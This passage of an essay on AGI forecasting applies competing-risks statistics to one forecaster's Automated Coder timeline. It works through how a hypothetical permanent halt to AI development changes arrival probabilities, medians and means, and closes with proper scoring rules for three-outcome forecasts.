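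A forecaster can remove much of this ambiguity by giving three probabilities for each date: that AGI has arrived, that something has prevented it, and that neither has happened yet. These are F₁, F₂ and S from the earlier formulas, so they add up to 100%. If readers see only the first, they can't tell how much of the remaining probability is for futures where AGI could still arrive. In medical research, *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality* similarly recommends presenting results for the competing risks as well as for the main event, and *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* recommends that trials report even the competing events left out of their main outcome.

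The forecast should also give the chance that AGI never arrives, which a probability for a single date doesn't show, and list the events that count as preventing it. Any net or conditional figure needs to be labeled as such. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* plainly describes the net reading as the risk of an event "as if nothing else could happen before".

### Halstead's Automated Coder forecast

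In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. These forecasts assume that AI development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible.

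Now suppose that one other event, a permanent worldwide halt to AI development, can happen before AGI arrives, with a hazard of 5% a year. The evidence in the previous section doesn't support a rate this high, but a high rate makes the effect easy to see.

The first step is to convert Halstead's percentages into hazards. If there are no halts, the share of futures still without AGI falls from 100% to 40% over the 3.38 years from mid-August 2026 to the start of January 2030, so a constant hazard would be −ln(0.4)/3.38, or 27.1% a year. Over the next five years the share falls from 40% to 20%, so the hazard would be ln(2)/5, or 13.9% a year.

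With halts included, the share of futures in which neither event has happened by January 2030 is 0.4 × exp(−0.05 × 3.38), or 33.8%, down from 40% without halts. The Automated Coder came first in 27.1/32.1, or 84.4%, of the other 66.2%, which is 55.9% of all futures. A halt came first in the remaining 10.3%.

The second period starts with the 33.8% still waiting, which falls to 33.8% × 0.5 × exp(−0.25), or 13.2%, by January 2035. Of the 20.6 points that leave the waiting group, a share of 13.9/18.9, or 15.2 points, is added to the Automated Coder's total, and 5.5 points are added to the halts.

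| Rate of permanent halts | Date | Automated Coder has arrived | Permanently halted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2030 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| None | January 2035 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.2% a year | January 2030 | 59.8% | 0.4% | 39.7% |
| 0.2% a year | January 2035 | 79.6% | 0.7% | 19.7% |
| 5% a year | January 2030 | 55.9% | 10.3% | 33.8% |
| 5% a year | January 2035 | 71.1% | 15.8% | 13.2% |

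(Some rows miss 100% by a tenth of a point because of rounding.)

At 0.2% a year the correction is hardly worth making. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* suggests allowing for competing events when they affect more than 10% of cases or are at least as common as the event of interest. The 10% threshold is somewhat arbitrary and comes from drug trials, but a forecaster who used it here would make the correction at 5% a year and not at 0.2%.

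Assuming constant hazards makes little difference to the arrival figures. According to the chart Lifland and colleagues published with the forecast, Halstead also gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2029. Using those dates as extra points raises the arrival figures by only 0.2 percentage points.

The assumption that halts are independent of technical progress matters more. If 10.3% of futures still end in a halt by January 2030, but governments always step in just before the Automated Coder would have arrived, every halt prevents an arrival and the 55.9% falls to 49.7%. If halts only happened in futures where progress was too slow for it to arrive by then anyway, the figure would stay at 60%. Governments seem more likely to act when AI is advancing fast, so the true figure is probably below 55.9%.

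Even the corrected figures are not quite the actual chance of arrival, because Halstead's condition also excludes temporary pauses and the calculation does not account for them.

These numbers also no longer reflect Halstead's views. By November, Lifland and colleagues, including Halstead, thought their Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is harder than replacing programmers.

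### Means, medians and other dates

People often give a date instead of a probability. In *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, Koby Lewis (2026) describes being confused by remarks like "I have a two-year AGI timeline" and at first taking the two years to be a mean. Two years can't be the mean if AGI may never arrive, because the mean is then infinite, or undefined if "never" doesn't count as a date.

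Halstead's 90% date was January 2050, which implies a hazard of 4.6% a year after January 2035. The next table illustrates the alternatives using Halstead's forecast, assuming that this hazard continues indefinitely.

| Summary | No halts | Halts at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Date by which arrival is 25% likely | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| Date by which arrival is 50% likely (median) | March 2029 | About June 2029 |
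| Date by which arrival is 75% likely | May 2033 | Early 2045 |
| Date by which arrival is 80% likely | January 2035 | None |
| Mean | August 2034 | Infinite or undefined |
| Mean among futures where it ever arrives | August 2034 | March 2030 |

Lewis mentions the conditional mean, in the last row, as one thing people might have in mind. It is a poor choice here because adding a risk that AI development stops forever makes the mean date more than four years earlier.

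Lewis guesses that most people mean the median, as Metaculus and several other forecasting projects do. In this example, the median moves by only about three months. But the median, like any other percentile, exists only if the chance of arrival eventually reaches that level. With halts at 5% a year, the Automated Coder has a 77% chance of ever arriving, so there is no date by which it is 80% likely. Percentiles just below that maximum exist but are unstable, which is why the 75% date moves by nearly 12 years. Dates for the early percentiles are therefore the safest for a forecaster to give.

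The probability that AGI arrives by a named date is defined even if AGI might never arrive. Lewis suggests stating the chance of "never" next to the timeline if it isn't negligible. In the example, that chance is about 23%, and the guess about the distant future barely affects it. By January 2050, a halt has come first in 21% of futures and only 3% are still undecided, so the chance of "never" must be between 21% and 24%.

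A forecast can also give probabilities for successive periods. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord breaks down one of Kokotajlo's forecasts of transformative AI by US presidential term. The chance is 28% in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after, with the remaining 24% spread over later terms. This is easy to follow, but it omits futures in which transformative AI never comes, which should get part of the last 24%.

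A reader asked Ord how to explain such a forecast to friends who don't think in distributions. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Someone else suggested giving three percentiles, as American universities do for applicants' test scores, but the first reader expected three numbers to confuse more than 90% of people. The chances of three outcomes by a single date may be easier to understand than three percentiles, because they resemble a forecast for a three-candidate election. If there is room for only one number, it should be the actual chance of arrival by a stated date, because most listeners will assume that is what the number means.

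### A vague forecast and a repaired one

Here is a sentence that a newspaper might print about Halstead's forecast:

> There is an 80% chance that AI will replace programmers by 2035.

The forecast "an 80% chance that AI will replace programmers by 2035" leaves out the condition that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. It is also unclear whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2035. "Replace programmers" could mean that one company could do without them or that most programmers have lost their jobs, and these might happen years apart. The remaining 20% seems to cover worlds where programmers are still working, but it could also include worlds with no people in them.

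With the illustrative 5% rate, a repaired version would be:

> This forecast dates from August 2026. By 1 January 2035, there is a 71% chance that the leading AI company could do without human programmers, a 16% chance that a permanent worldwide ban on AI development has come first, and a 13% chance of neither. There is about a 23% chance that this milestone is never reached. These figures assume no temporary slowdowns and a 5% yearly risk of a permanent ban, unrelated to how fast AI is advancing. If a ban were impossible, the 71% would be 80%. The figures leave out extinction and permanent collapse; including these would probably lower the 71% by less than a percentage point.

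This is too long for a headline, but it fits in the first paragraph of a forecast. The second-to-last sentence may be the most useful part, because a reader who thinks the 5% is absurd can use it to go back to the 80% and apply a different rate.

### Which number for which decision

The purpose of a forecast determines which figure should come first, and for comparing technical models it should be the net probability. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. If Halstead alone had allowed for halts at 5% a year, the medians would still have been roughly comparable. The 90% dates would not have been, because Halstead's forecast would never have reached 90%, while Kokotajlo's reached it in April 2030 and Lifland's in October 2070.

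People who plan safety work need to know how likely their work is to be both finished in time and needed. Suppose a project will take until January 2035 and is useful only if it is ready before the Automated Coder arrives. With halts at 5% a year, the Automated Coder has a 71.1% chance of arriving by then and a 77.4% chance of ever arriving, so the chance that it arrives after the project is finished is only 6.3%. That is less than a third of the 20% chance of success you would get by subtracting the net figure of 80% from 100%.

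Ord's example of a long project is a book with a one-in-five chance of coming out too late, and Ord says this risk leaves 80% of the book's expected value intact. That is correct if the book is worth as much in a future without transformative AI as in one where transformative AI arrives later. A book about preparing for AI would probably be worth less in a future without it.

Someone judging a policy that changes the risk of catastrophe should compare all three outcomes with and without the policy. Suppose the preventing event in the example is a catastrophe rather than a ban, and a treaty cuts the rate of catastrophe from 5% to 0.2% a year.

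| By January 2035 | Without the treaty | With the treaty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder has arrived | 71.1% | 79.6% | +8.5 points |
| Catastrophe came first | 15.8% | 0.7% | −15.0 points |
| Neither | 13.2% | 19.7% | +6.5 points |

The treaty's main benefit is in the second row, and the other two rows show what happens instead in the futures where the treaty prevents that event. Young and colleagues also define an effect on the chance that either event has happened, which is the sum of the first two changes. Here that chance falls by 6.5 points, but you can't tell from that number alone that one event has become more likely and the other much less likely.

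The other figures would mislead anyone trying to judge the treaty. The net probability is 80% with or without it. The chance of AGI arriving, given that no catastrophe has come first, falls from 84% to 80% with the treaty, which could be mistaken for evidence that the treaty slowed AI down.

If the events that could prevent AGI include both bans and catastrophes, the forecast should list them separately. A legislator who wants a permanent ban would welcome a rise in the probability of a ban but be alarmed by a rise in the probability of a catastrophe.

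### Scoring three outcomes

A forecast with three outcomes needs a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities for all of them. Guan (2021), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models*, and Alberge, Maladière and colleagues (2024), in *Survival Models*, both use a logarithmic score. Guan scores the forecast on the kind of event and its exact date together. Alberge and colleagues score the probabilities at a fixed date, which is simpler for a forecast in this form. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so it is zero if that probability was 100% and infinite if it was 0%.

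If a forecaster states probabilities a, b and c for arrived, prevented and neither, the expected penalty is

−(F₁ ln a + F₂ ln b + S ln c).

Among probabilities that add up to 100%, only a = F₁, b = F₂ and c = S minimize the expected penalty, so the rule is strictly proper.

The next table scores two forecasters on whether the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030. One puts the rate of halts at 5% a year and the other at 0.2%, and each states the probabilities that follow from their own rate.

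| | Penalty for the 5% forecaster | Penalty for the 0.2% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder has arrived | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Permanently halted | 2.27 | 5.42 |
| Neither | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Average if the true rate is 5% | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Average if the true rate is 0.2% | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Each forecaster does better on average if their own view is correct, but a single result is weak evidence for either view. Even if the true rate is 5%, there is a 90% chance that no halt has come first by January 2030, in which case the 0.2% forecaster gets the lower penalty. A fair comparison would need many questions with the same structure, perhaps about bans on other technologies.

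The Brier score also has a version for competing risks. Alberge and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score because they think it captures uncertainty better. Guan adds that the logarithmic score discourages extreme probabilities for very rare events. This helps when a forecaster is tempted to put 0% on "permanently halted". If a halt did happen, the Brier penalty for that 0% would be limited, unlike the logarithmic one.

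Nobody can tell in January 2030 whether a ban is permanent. The question could replace "permanently halted" with something people can check, such as a worldwide ban that has been in force for two years and has no end date. The forecaster would then have to give probabilities for that event. Alternatively, the judges could score only whether the Automated Coder has arrived. A forecaster who gave arrival a 56% probability would get a penalty of −ln(0.44), or 0.82, if it hadn't arrived. This scoring still rewards honesty about arrival but doesn't test how the forecaster divided the other 44%.

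Guan's rule can also handle a question that closes early. If the site running it shut down in January 2028 before either event had happened, the forecaster's penalty would depend on the probability they had given to "neither" by that date. The proof that this is fair assumes that the closing date is independent of the events in the forecast. That assumption may hold if the site closes because it ran out of money, but not if it closes because humans have gone extinct.

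Alberge and colleagues handle missing results by giving more weight to the remaining cases. This can't work for extinction, because it leaves no survivors to weight more heavily.

A site can remove the reward for understating the risk of extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes that by January 2035 there is a 71% chance of an Automated Coder, a 15% chance of a ban, a 1% chance of extinction first and a 13% chance of none of these. Under the plain logarithmic rule, moving the 1% for extinction to the other outcomes lowers the penalty in every case where someone is left to score the forecast. The site can prevent this by dividing the other three probabilities by 99% before scoring them, so that the 71% counts as 71.7%. The forecaster then gains nothing by hiding the 1%, but has no incentive to report it accurately either, because a claim of 0% or 20% would score the same if the other three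 probabilities stayed in the same proportions.

The extinction figure therefore remains an opinion that no result will test. Such opinions can look as solid as any other forecast. For example, on an unscorable Metaculus question about when the last human would die in an AI catastrophe, 66 forecasters produced a median of March 2046.

Questions about nearer events can provide indirect evidence. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would substantially change their minds about AI risk. The interviews produced 75 questions, and the researchers estimated how informative each would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. People will be alive to score forecasts on the nearer questions. Those scores would show who is good at predicting the warning signs, but not whether anyone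 is right about how much each sign should change the probability of extinction.
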